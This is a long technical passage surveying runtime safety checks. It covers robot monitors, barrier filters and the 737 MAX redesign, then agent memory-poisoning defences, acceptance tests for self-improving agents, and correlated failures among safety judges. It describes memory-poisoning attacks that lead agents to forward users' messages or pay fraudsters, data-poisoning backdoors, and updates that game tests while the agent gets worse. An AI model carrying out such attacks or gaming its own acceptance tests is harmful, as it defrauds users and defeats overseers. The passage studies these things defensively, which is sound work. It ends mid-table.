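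The braking figure can also be wrong. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs 22 m to stop instead of 12 m. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover steered by a neural network. A separate monitor measured distances with LiDAR, which uses laser light, and limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, as obstacles came closer. In the closest zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers set the speed limits by experiment because the rover's wheels slid on the corridor floor. The monitor and the network ran on the same chip but in isolated virtual machines, and only the network's virtual machine had internet access.

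When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. But the attack did not alter the LiDAR data. The network and the monitor used the same LiDAR, so a false distance reading could have caused errors in both. The network was also much simpler than the models that control today's general-purpose robots.

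### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it entirely. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when the machine is safely inside the permitted region and zero at the edge. A filter then selects the command closest to the one the controller wanted, subject to

*dh*/*dt* + *αh*(*x*) ≥ 0

This limits how fast the machine may approach the edge, and the limit falls as the machine gets closer. Suppose *h* is the distance between a robot arm and a protected zone around a glass, and *α* is 2 per second. At 15 cm from the zone, the arm may approach at up to 30 cm/s. At 5 cm, the limit is 10 cm/s, and at the edge it is zero. If the controller wants to move the arm towards the glass and sideways at the same time, the filter can slow the approach without affecting the sideways motion.

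Papers differ on how much computing power these filters need. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that solving an optimisation problem at every step takes computing power, and that the filters can also chatter, meaning that the commands switch rapidly back and forth. It favours Simplex for machines with limited resources. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which applies barrier functions to robot arms, describes them as computationally fast. Whether the computation is a problem presumably depends on the machine.

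It isn't always possible to write down *h*. For example, no simple distance describes whether an arm is about to spill an open bag of sweets. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) used a neural network to learn the function for this task. Without a filter, the robot always spilled the bag. A filter that switched to a backup near the limit barely let the robot lift it, which shows why smaller corrections are useful. However, the protection a learned function gives is limited by what the network has learned.

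### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved both a false sensor reading and insufficient limits on the resulting commands. The aircraft has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing therefore added MCAS, a software function that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high.

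The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that the aircraft's original design had two angle-of-attack sensors, but false data from one could activate MCAS. If the false reading continued, MCAS reset whenever the pilots used the electric trim switch to correct the stabilizer, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that was miscalibrated during a repair, and nobody detected the error.

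The redesign changed both the handling of the sensors and the commands:

| Weakness | Change |
| --- | --- |
| One sensor could activate MCAS | If the two sensors differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| MCAS could activate again and again | It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
| Commands could add up | One activation moves the stabilizer by at most 2.5°, and an overall limit preserves enough control for the pilots |
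| A fault in a flight control computer could move the stabilizer | Each computer compares the other's stabilizer commands with its own calculation and can shut them off |

The 5.5° threshold involves the same compromise as any residual test. The sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage and normally differ a little, so a much lower threshold would switch MCAS off unnecessarily. When the disagreement is below the threshold, the software uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous output, which reduces the effect of an oscillating sensor.

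With two sensors, the formula from Fawzi and colleagues gives zero correctable faults. So when they disagree, the software switches MCAS off instead of trying to work out which sensor is right. This is acceptable because the aircraft normally flies outside the conditions where MCAS is needed. It wouldn't work for a function the aircraft needed constantly.

The command limits also provide protection when the sensors can't be compared. If the computer detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues with only the other. A second, undetected failure could then activate MCAS falsely, but the software would limit it to a single command of at most 2.5°. The FAA considers two independent failures in one flight extremely improbable.

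With the redesign, pilots of every 737 MAX also get a warning when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Previously, the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the new software and a test of the sensors.

### Filters on robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Because nobody can fully verify such a model, researchers have begun to put the checks described above between the model and the motors. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies a barrier function to a whole chunk of upcoming actions. In its demonstration, a real robot that knocked over a bottle without the barrier function went around the bottle with it and finished the task.

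Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, gives a fuller test. The filter works with a VLA called π0.5 and doesn't change its weights:

1. At the start of a task, a vision-language model names an object that the robot shouldn't touch, such as a glass near a dish it has to pick up.
2. A detector finds the object in the camera images, and depth measurements provide an ellipsoid around it.
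3. Software tracks the object's movement in the images and moves the ellipsoid with it.
4. Before each movement, a barrier program makes the smallest change to the VLA's command that should keep five other ellipsoids, covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, away from the object.

Agarwal compared the filter with two others, AEGIS and OSCBF, in simulation under six conditions. The object stood still in one condition and moved in different ways in the other five. Each filter had 624 runs per condition. "Disturbed" means the object moved more than 1 mm beyond any motion that was part of the test.

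| Filter | Object disturbed | Task completed | Completed without disturbing the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| OSCBF | 49.0% | 65.2% | 41.9% |
| AEGIS | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

The improvement over no filter is large. The filters are harder to compare with each other because they protect different parts of the robot, and the difference between Agarwal's filter and AEGIS in the last column isn't statistically significant. If only recorded contact between robot and object counts, the rate fell from 53.9% without a filter to 13.2% with Agarwal's.

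A real robot arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. Sixteen runs per condition are too few for a precise estimate, but the differences are in the same direction as in the simulations.

Agarwal also measured how much the filter's protection depends on knowing where the object is. When the object moved 30 cm and then stopped, the robot disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without a filter. A filter that kept using the object's starting position reduced the rate to 30.3%. Tracking the object reduced it to 22.4%, and perfect information about its shape and motion to 18.4%. In 6 of the 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected a different object.

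Better sensing therefore helps, but other failures remain. The mathematical guarantee assumes continuous control, a fixed object and an exact model of the arm, none of which holds here. The upper arm and elbow have no protection. When the barrier program finds no command that satisfies all its limits, the filter carries out the VLA's original command, which departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults just when the danger may be greatest. A Simplex-style backup controller would be an improvement, though stopping isn't necessarily safe if the object is moving towards the arm.

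When the filter prevents a collision, the robot sometimes doesn't finish its task. In a separate test with stationary objects, the share of runs that avoided the object but didn't complete the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when a version of the filter was used. The VLA doesn't receive the filter's corrections while it is carrying out a chunk of actions, so it may keep commanding movement in a direction that the filter blocks.

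### Warning that a learned controller is failing

A barrier function protects against a specified hazard, but a robot can also fail by dropping a cup or getting stuck. Other monitors check for signs of failure in general. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes such a monitor as a function that computes a score from the observations and actions so far and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The monitor is meant to warn early with few false alarms. It resembles a residual test, but compares a run with successful behaviour instead of a physical prediction.

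*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two detectors. One measures whether the robot's successive action plans are consistent, which helps catch erratic movement. A stalled robot's plans can also be consistent, so the other detector uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the task is progressing.

These detectors assess what the robot has done so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what would follow from the proposed action and uses that prediction to estimate the risk of failure before the robot moves. This is closer to Simplex, but a learned model makes the prediction and there is no proven region from which the robot can recover.

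The way these monitors' thresholds are set limits which error rates can be guaranteed. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold using successful runs held back from training, and varies it over the course of a task because normal scores also vary. This controls the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the old ones, but not the miss rate, because successful runs contain no failures. A new kitchen or different lighting can also make the threshold unreliable, and *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating on deliberately altered examples makes detectors more robust to such changes. If the robot learns on the job, its threshold may also be out of date, because it may come from the successful runs of an earlier version.

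## Checking what the agent learns

An agent can delete the email that contained the false account number and still pay the fraudster months later, because the number is now in its memory. A check on the email or the payment covers one event, but a learned update can affect every later task that uses it. The evidence for judging an update also gets harder to find over time. A clerk who sees 9026 in a supplier's entry in June can't tell that it came from an email in March unless the harness recorded the source.

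*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) uses a benchmark called Trojan Hippo that tests this kind of delay. An attacker sends an email to an agent that manages a user's mailbox, and the agent stores part of it in memory. Many sessions later, the user mentions a sensitive topic such as finance or health. The agent then retrieves the stored text and follows its instructions to send the user's message to the attacker. In the benchmark's original tests without a defence, the attack was at least as successful after 100 unrelated sessions as at the start.

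### Scoring entries for trust

One simple defence is to give each memory entry a trust score and ignore entries below a threshold. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker is an ordinary user who gets the agent to store a note that one patient's data "now lives under" another patient's number. The agent then answers later questions about the first patient with the second patient's records. Like the false bank notice, the note makes a plausible claim that an identifier has changed.

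The score combined several signals, including a test run of the agent's code and a search for suspicious patterns, and it fell as an entry got older. The threshold was hard to set because the memory accepted nothing when it was too strict and let subtle attacks through when it was too loose. Lowering the scores of old entries also seems wrong for bank details. The supplier's real account, 4471, may have been on file for years, so its score would fall more with age than that of 9026, which arrived yesterday.

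Correct entries already in memory made a bigger difference. Sunil and colleagues tried 50 versions of the attack. With an empty memory, 62% succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to about 7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 53% to zero.

This protection depends partly on how the agent searches its memory. The agent retrieved the stored entries whose spelling was closest to the new question, and correct entries about the patient were closer than the attacker's, which also contained a second patient's number. An attacker who knew this could write entries that matched the expected question more closely. The protection also requires the correct entries to stay in memory. If an agent overwrites 4471 with 9026, it has no correct entry left to retrieve. The experiment used only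 one pair of patients and one question.

### Tracing a memory to its source

With a provenance label, the system doesn't have to judge an entry by how suspicious it looks, but the label has to survive when the agent rewrites the information. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) shows why a digital signature isn't enough. If the agent summarises a fraudulent email, then signs and stores the summary, the signature is valid and correctly identifies the agent as the writer, but it reveals nothing about the email.

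Their system, MemLineage, therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. Every entry has a risk level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and every link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the older entry influenced the newer one. A new entry *c* gets the highest risk level among the parents *p* whose weight exceeds a threshold *τ*:

level(*c*) = max { level(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

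Suppose the false notice arrives in March at level 3. The agent stores a summary of it, and in April it uses the summary to write an overview of supplier changes. If both links are above the threshold, the overview is also at level 3. When the agent requests a payment to 9026 in June based on the overview, MemLineage blocks the request. The agent can still use the overview to answer a clerk's questions.

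Ouyang and Hou prove that the label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link's weight exceeds the threshold. The protection therefore depends on how accurate the weights are. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything that was in the prompt when the agent wrote the entry. This never loses a recorded source, but it causes label creep, where labels spread to entries that the source didn't influence. A judge can instead estimate how much each earlier entry influenced the new one, but it may miss a real influence. In one simulated case, the first weight was 0.9 and each later weight was 30% lower than the one before, giving 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four rewrites and is lost at the fifth.

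When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. This departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults, and an attacker could exploit it by getting the judge to assign low weights. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and note that a company can reverse the default if it accepts more false alarms.

Ouyang and Hou's main experiment used scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three attack types, and MemLineage stopped all three. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but doesn't show how it performs when a model decides what to write and do. In a small live test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session and relied on the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs. With MemLineage it did so in none of 20, but with so few runs the true rate could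 be as high as 16%. They left for future work the case of an attacker who probes the deployed system to find its threshold.

MemLineage can also repair a request instead of refusing it. In six attacked banking tasks from AgentDojo, it replaced the attacker's payee with the payee on a trusted bill. The agent then completed five of the six tasks, compared with four when MemLineage only refused. But the trusted bills came from the benchmark's own answers. A company would need a supplier file of similar quality, and if it had one, the agent would have little reason to remember bank details.

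### Hiding a memory until someone confirms it

MemLineage lets the agent read untrusted memories and tries to track their influence. PerMIT prevents the agent from reading them. It uses the separation between a planner and a quarantined reader, and extends it to everything the agent has stored. The planning model can use memory only through seven operations:

| Operation | What it does | What the planner gets back |
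| --- | --- | --- |
| Write | Stores a note the planner composed | An acknowledgement |
| Recall | Fetches an entry | The text if the entry is trusted, otherwise a handle |
| Fill | Has the reader search untrusted memory | A handle |
| Crystallize | Has the reader summarise untrusted memory | A handle; the summary stays untrusted |
| Display | Shows content to the user | An acknowledgement |
| Confirm | Asks for approval of an exact value for a named tool | Yes or no; after a yes, the value becomes readable |
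| Evict | Deletes an entry | An acknowledgement |

A search that finds nothing also returns a handle, so an attacker can't send a signal by making an entry appear or disappear. Here is how the false bank notice would pass through the system:

1. In March, the agent fetches the notice from the mailbox. The harness stores it as untrusted and gives the planner only a handle.
2. The planner asks for a summary of the supplier's bank details. The reader writes one containing 9026, and the planner gets another handle.
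3. In June, a clerk types "Pay the supplier's latest invoice." The planner asks the reader to find the account number and gets a third handle.
4. The planner requests a payment to that handle. This triggers a confirmation, which displays 9026, its source, the clerk's instruction and the payment tool.
5. If the answer is no, the payment doesn't happen. If it is yes, the harness makes the payment and stores a trusted copy of 9026 for use with the payment tool.

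Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first is that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it, character for character, for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted content. If the confirmation step shows the user the same things in both runs and the user makes the same decisions, the planner behaves identically. Hidden text can therefore affect the planner only by changing what the user sees or decides. The Lean proofs cover a single user's memory but not some extensions, such as batch approvals.

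The first theorem assumes that approval means the user intends to use that exact value with that tool. A language model that approves values on the user's behalf can break this assumption by approving an account the clerk would have rejected. If the clerk believes the email and sincerely intends to pay 9026, the assumption holds but the money is still lost. Jiang and colleagues state that "trusted" refers to a value's origin and authorisation, not to whether it is true.

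Each approval also lets the agent keep using one value with one tool, whatever the task, date or other values involved. Once a clerk has approved 9026 for the payment tool, the agent can use it again without asking, and the guarantee wouldn't stop it from sending a different supplier's money there by mistake. For payments, it would be safer to tie each approval to a supplier and an amount, but the current theorems don't cover such approvals.

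On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded against PerMIT when a language model answered its confirmation requests. Without a defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks on one common kind of memory succeeded, depending on the agent's model. Even when PerMIT approved every request automatically, at most 10% of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping the text away from the planner, and the results give little evidence about how well a model detects a bad value. With about 20 attacks in each configuration, a result of zero is consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. Jiang and colleagues didn't search for attacks designed to fool the confirming model.

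The confirmations made the agents less useful. In the main comparison, models checking their own agent's requests wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of harmless ones, and two smaller models wrongly rejected 8% to 32%. In an accounts-payable department, someone would have to sort out an invoice after each wrong rejection.

PerMIT can also share memories among users. Once ten users have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it without asking, and a panel reviews disputed entries. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if each honest reviewer catches at least 60% of poisoned entries, an attempt to get one accepted succeeds at most 0.9% of the time. Requiring more approvals barely lowers this limit, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the dispute panel. In their live test, none of 12 planted entries reached the shared memory. But agents given the unfiltered shared knowledge scored higher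 on average than agents given the filtered version, so the filter probably also removed some useful knowledge.

### Testing a change to a skill

A learned skill is harder to judge by its source than an account number is, because an agent might derive a bad rule from dozens of legitimate invoices. A person can read the rule, but reading it won't show every task it affects. The usual solution is an acceptance test that compares the agent's performance with and without the rule.

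Many systems keep any change that raises the average score on a set of test tasks. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that the average can rise by luck, or even when the agent now fails tasks it used to complete. Their method compares the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and counts wins (tasks only the new version completes) and losses (tasks only the old version completes).

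Suppose the accounts-payable agent completes 60 of 100 test tasks. A revised skill completes 64, with 12 wins and 8 losses. For *n* tasks, *w* wins and *ℓ* losses, the standard error of the lead is

SE = √(*w* + *ℓ* − (*w* − *ℓ*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(20 − 0.16) / 100 ≈ 4.5 points

The lead is 4 points, which is less than one standard error. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion: if the revision made no real difference, each of the 20 changed results would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, and 12 or more wins would occur about 25% of the time. This evidence is too weak to justify keeping the revision. With 12 wins and only 2 losses, the chance would be about 0.6%, and the company could accept the revision with some confidence.

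Using the same tasks for both versions makes the comparison more precise. If the company had tested each version on a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been larger, about 6.9 points, because one set might have been easier than the other.

SAGE can also count a loss more heavily than a win. If a loss counts double, the revised skill has a net score of 12 − (2 × 8) = −4, and SAGE rejects it regardless of luck. Another setting limits the share of previously completed tasks that a change may break. But both settings treat all tasks alike, and one of the eight losses might be the only task where the agent used to notice a fraudulent change of bank details. The company could keep such tasks in a separate set and allow no losses there.

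Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with four open-weight models on five benchmarks, including mathematics, spreadsheets and office documents. Under the old rule, accepted changes broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already do. SAGE reduced this share in 19 of 20 settings and matched it in the other. Part of this reduction is by design, because SAGE rejects changes that break too much. Final scores are better evidence, and they were higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The paired comparison alone gave 6.2 points of this gain, and the statistical test added the other 2.5.

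### Testing many candidates

An agent that improves itself will propose many changes, which weakens any test it has to pass. Suppose it proposes 20 changes that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the company would keep a useless change 64% of the time, even though each test has only a 5% error rate. The best candidate's score will also be misleadingly high. If none of the 20 changes makes a difference and each measured lead has a standard error of 4.5 points, the highest lead will average around 8 points.

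The company could require stronger evidence. If each of the 20 candidates has only a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. The company could also choose the best candidate on one set of tasks, then test it once more on tasks not used to choose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE does neither. Its test controls the error rate for one comparison, but SAGE reuses the same tasks for every proposed change.

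### An agent that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, used reserved tasks to check changes to an agent's weights. Although the aim is to build robots that learn on the job, the experiment took place in a text simulation of household chores. The agent, which ran a model with 27 billion parameters, worked during a "day" and tried to improve its own weights during the following "night":

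1. It read the record of its work and looked for a common failure. About a third of its steps achieved nothing, because it reasoned until it reached the length limit and never chose an action.
2. It compared its internal activity on long and short replies, and wrote a small program that changed one block of its weights.
3. The harness ran the old and new versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. It labelled any difference smaller than two standard errors as noise.
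4. After as many rounds of testing as the budget allowed, the agent could request one final comparison on 256 reserved tasks.
5. The agent kept the change only if the original failure was clearly less common and the share of completed tasks hadn't clearly fallen.

The agent kept one change in four nights. That night, it first edited the wrong place and then changed the weights in the wrong direction, and the paired tests revealed both mistakes. On another night, a change looked good on the practice tasks but not on the reserved ones, so the agent withdrew it.

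Fan and colleagues then ran both versions on tasks the agent had not used for practice or confirmation, 48 times each. The share completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, and wasted steps fell from 45.9% to 39.5%. Even with this useful change, the new version failed in many runs where the old one succeeded. Only the new version completed the task in 15.5% of paired runs, and only the old one did in 11.9%.

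With those rates, a single run of 256 tasks would give a standard error of about 3.3 points, nearly as large as the real improvement of 3.6. The nightly confirmation was therefore too small to establish that the agent completed more tasks, and a check of this size could easily miss a small decline. It could detect the fall in wasted steps because that measure was more precise.

Repeated testing also remains a problem over longer periods. A change that makes no difference has about a 2.3% chance of appearing better by two standard errors. If the agent submitted one such change every night, it would have a roughly even chance of keeping at least one within a month.

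The harness ran the tests and calculated the results, although Fan and colleagues describe the agent as its own examiner. This mattered when a smaller 9-billion-parameter model edited its weights without ever requesting a practice test, because the final comparison showed that the edit didn't work. The agent still decided whether to keep or withdraw each change, but a company could easily use a fixed rule for that instead.

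### Training data that looks harmless

Acceptance tests can miss behaviour that appears only in situations the test tasks don't include. A company that trains its agent on past work can also inspect the data first and remove anything that seems likely to teach the agent bad behaviour, but harmful data can look harmless.

Automated filters can often stop an attack when the harmful intent is visible in the training examples. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) describes an attack that hides this intent. A model instructed to hold a chosen bias writes examples, and the attacker filters them and trains another model on the rest. The examples look harmless to both people and automated filters, but they can still pass on the bias.

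The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for requests from a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German, although training on a similar model's output can pass on habits that aren't visible in the text.

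They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had produced for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, so the ordinary lists must have contributed something besides extra training.

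Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists provided a contrast. Every example in the first dataset includes both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, so the examples don't show which of the two goes with the German-speaking source. The ordinary lists include the task without the name, so the name distinguishes the two sources, and the model learns to associate it with German.

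The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. Developers use this technique so that a model links bad behaviour to the instruction and avoids it otherwise. After training on only the cheating examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present. When 80% of the training data was normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

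These experiments used small models, and one model learned to speak German even without the ordinary lists when it had enough poisoned ones. But the experiments show a weakness in checking each batch of data separately. Suppose the accounts-payable agent learns from thousands of past invoices, and a fraudster has influenced the examples from one supplier. A company that trains a trial model on that supplier's batch alone may find nothing wrong. When the final model also trains on honest invoices from other suppliers, the contrast could make the supplier's name a trigger. Testing this final model would be better, but only if the test includes that supplier.

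### Why no acceptance test is perfect

Every acceptance test so far can make mistakes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test can avoid them entirely if an update can be any computer program. Specifically, if a test *V* takes the current agent *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects *q*, it cannot accept every true improvement and nothing else.

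The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a perfect test *V* exists, and let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now construct a replacement *q* that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the result implies:

- If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0.
- If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1.

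If the test accepts *q*, it has accepted a program that is no better than *p*, and if it rejects *q*, it has rejected an improvement. The test is wrong in both cases, so no perfect test exists. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

For the accounts-payable agent, *q* would be an update that contains a copy of the company's acceptance test and pays suppliers correctly only if the test would reject the update. Nobody would write this by accident, but the proof uses an extreme case of a more ordinary problem, in which whatever proposes the updates learns to predict the test and passes it without improving the agent.

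The theorem rules out only a test that both never accepts a bad update and never misses a good one. A test can meet the first guarantee alone by rejecting every update, or the second alone by accepting every update. A more useful test accepts an update only with a mathematical proof that it is better. Moser and colleagues show that such a test would never accept a bad update but would miss infinitely many good ones. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this proof-based approach, proposed in 2003 as the Gödel machine, with newer systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keep changes that do well in tests.

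Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each update. A computer could try every possible sequence of coin flips and accept an update whenever most of them lead to acceptance, which would give the perfect test that the theorem rules out. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to construct a program like *q*, but such a program still exists, and repeated rejections can reveal how the test works. The theorem doesn't apply to a test that consults a person, since a person's judgement isn't a fixed program, but people also make mistakes.

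### What a time limit restores

A company can avoid the theorem by limiting the number of updates it tests and the time each one gets on each task. A computer can then run them all and accept one that scores higher within the time limit. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, never accepts an update with a lower or equal measured score, and always finds an improvement if one of the candidates is better by that measure. The trick with *q* no longer works because *q* has to run the whole test inside itself and runs out of time.

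But the guarantee applies only to the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score while making the agent worse. Suppose the test has six invoices, each with a ten-minute limit. At first, the agent handles all six correctly but misses every time limit because it has a clerk phone the supplier each time. Each update removes the phone call for two invoices. The agent then pays one of them correctly within the limit and pays the other to the wrong account.

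| Updates accepted | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, with 2*k* tasks, the measured score can rise from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. This can happen without an attack, and there is no statistical error to correct because every measured improvement is real. The paired comparison in SAGE would also miss the decline if it used the same time limit, since it would count one win and no losses for each update.

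A longer test would show the decline. If the company occasionally gave the agent two days per invoice, the original version would score 6 and the latest one 3. Moser and colleagues recommend combining frequent short tests with occasional long ones, though they don't know how far quality could fall between long tests if the updates adapt to the schedule. The company would also need to keep earlier versions of its agent so that it could restore one, and to review the payments made since that version was replaced.

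## Whether several checks fail together

The company may now have checks on the agent's emails, payments and learned updates, but each check misses something. These gaps matter much more if all the checks miss the same things than if one check catches what another misses.

### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of fraudulent payments. If their errors are unrelated, the second check catches 90% of the frauds that the first one missed, so only 1% get past both. A third check of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. This is the usual argument for layering checks. It tacitly assumes that the checks are independent, which means that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely.

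For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of frauds that both miss is exactly

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Multiplication gives the right answer only when *ρ* is 0. In the example, a correlation of 0.4 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 4.6%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, and the second check then adds nothing.

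One source of correlation is common-cause failure, in which several checks fail at once for the same reason. If the fraudulent account 9026 gets into the supplier file, every check that compares payments with that file will approve payments to it, however many such checks the company runs.

If any one check can block a payment, correlation between checks reduces the total number of false alarms. Two independent checks that each block 1% of genuine payments will together block almost 2%, but they will block fewer if they tend to block the same ones.

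### Programs written by separate people

Software engineers faced the problem of checks failing together decades ago, in N-version programming. Separate programmers write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

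Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

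Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right in 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Similar training doesn't explain the shared faults well, because programs from different universities had some of the same ones. Knight and Leveson also didn't find that the specification caused them. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is either 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately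 make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson tested one small application and concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently in life-critical software, which must almost never fail.

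Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages, of which 48 in total passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed:

| Language | Expected if independent | Observed |
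| --- | --- | --- |
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

Using several programs together was more reliable on average than using one, but the programs' errors were not independent, even though different people or AI systems had written them.

### A rule layer and four judges

The same question applies to checks on an agent's actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared a rule layer of 174 text patterns with four judges on 1,119 labelled actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. Of these, 560 were labelled as actions to block. Three of the judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All five checks examined the same proposed actions, and no attacker adapted to them.

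To compare combinations of checks, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. If *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the single miss rates, then *n* independent layers that each miss *g* would together miss *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to *P* gives

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

The rule layer alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. The geometric mean of these rates is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119. Both checks missed 7 of the 560 actions, so *P* is 0.0125 and *n* is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.1. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 29 of the same actions, so *P* is 0.0518 and *n* is −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3.

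| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted by multiplication | Measured together | Equivalent layers |
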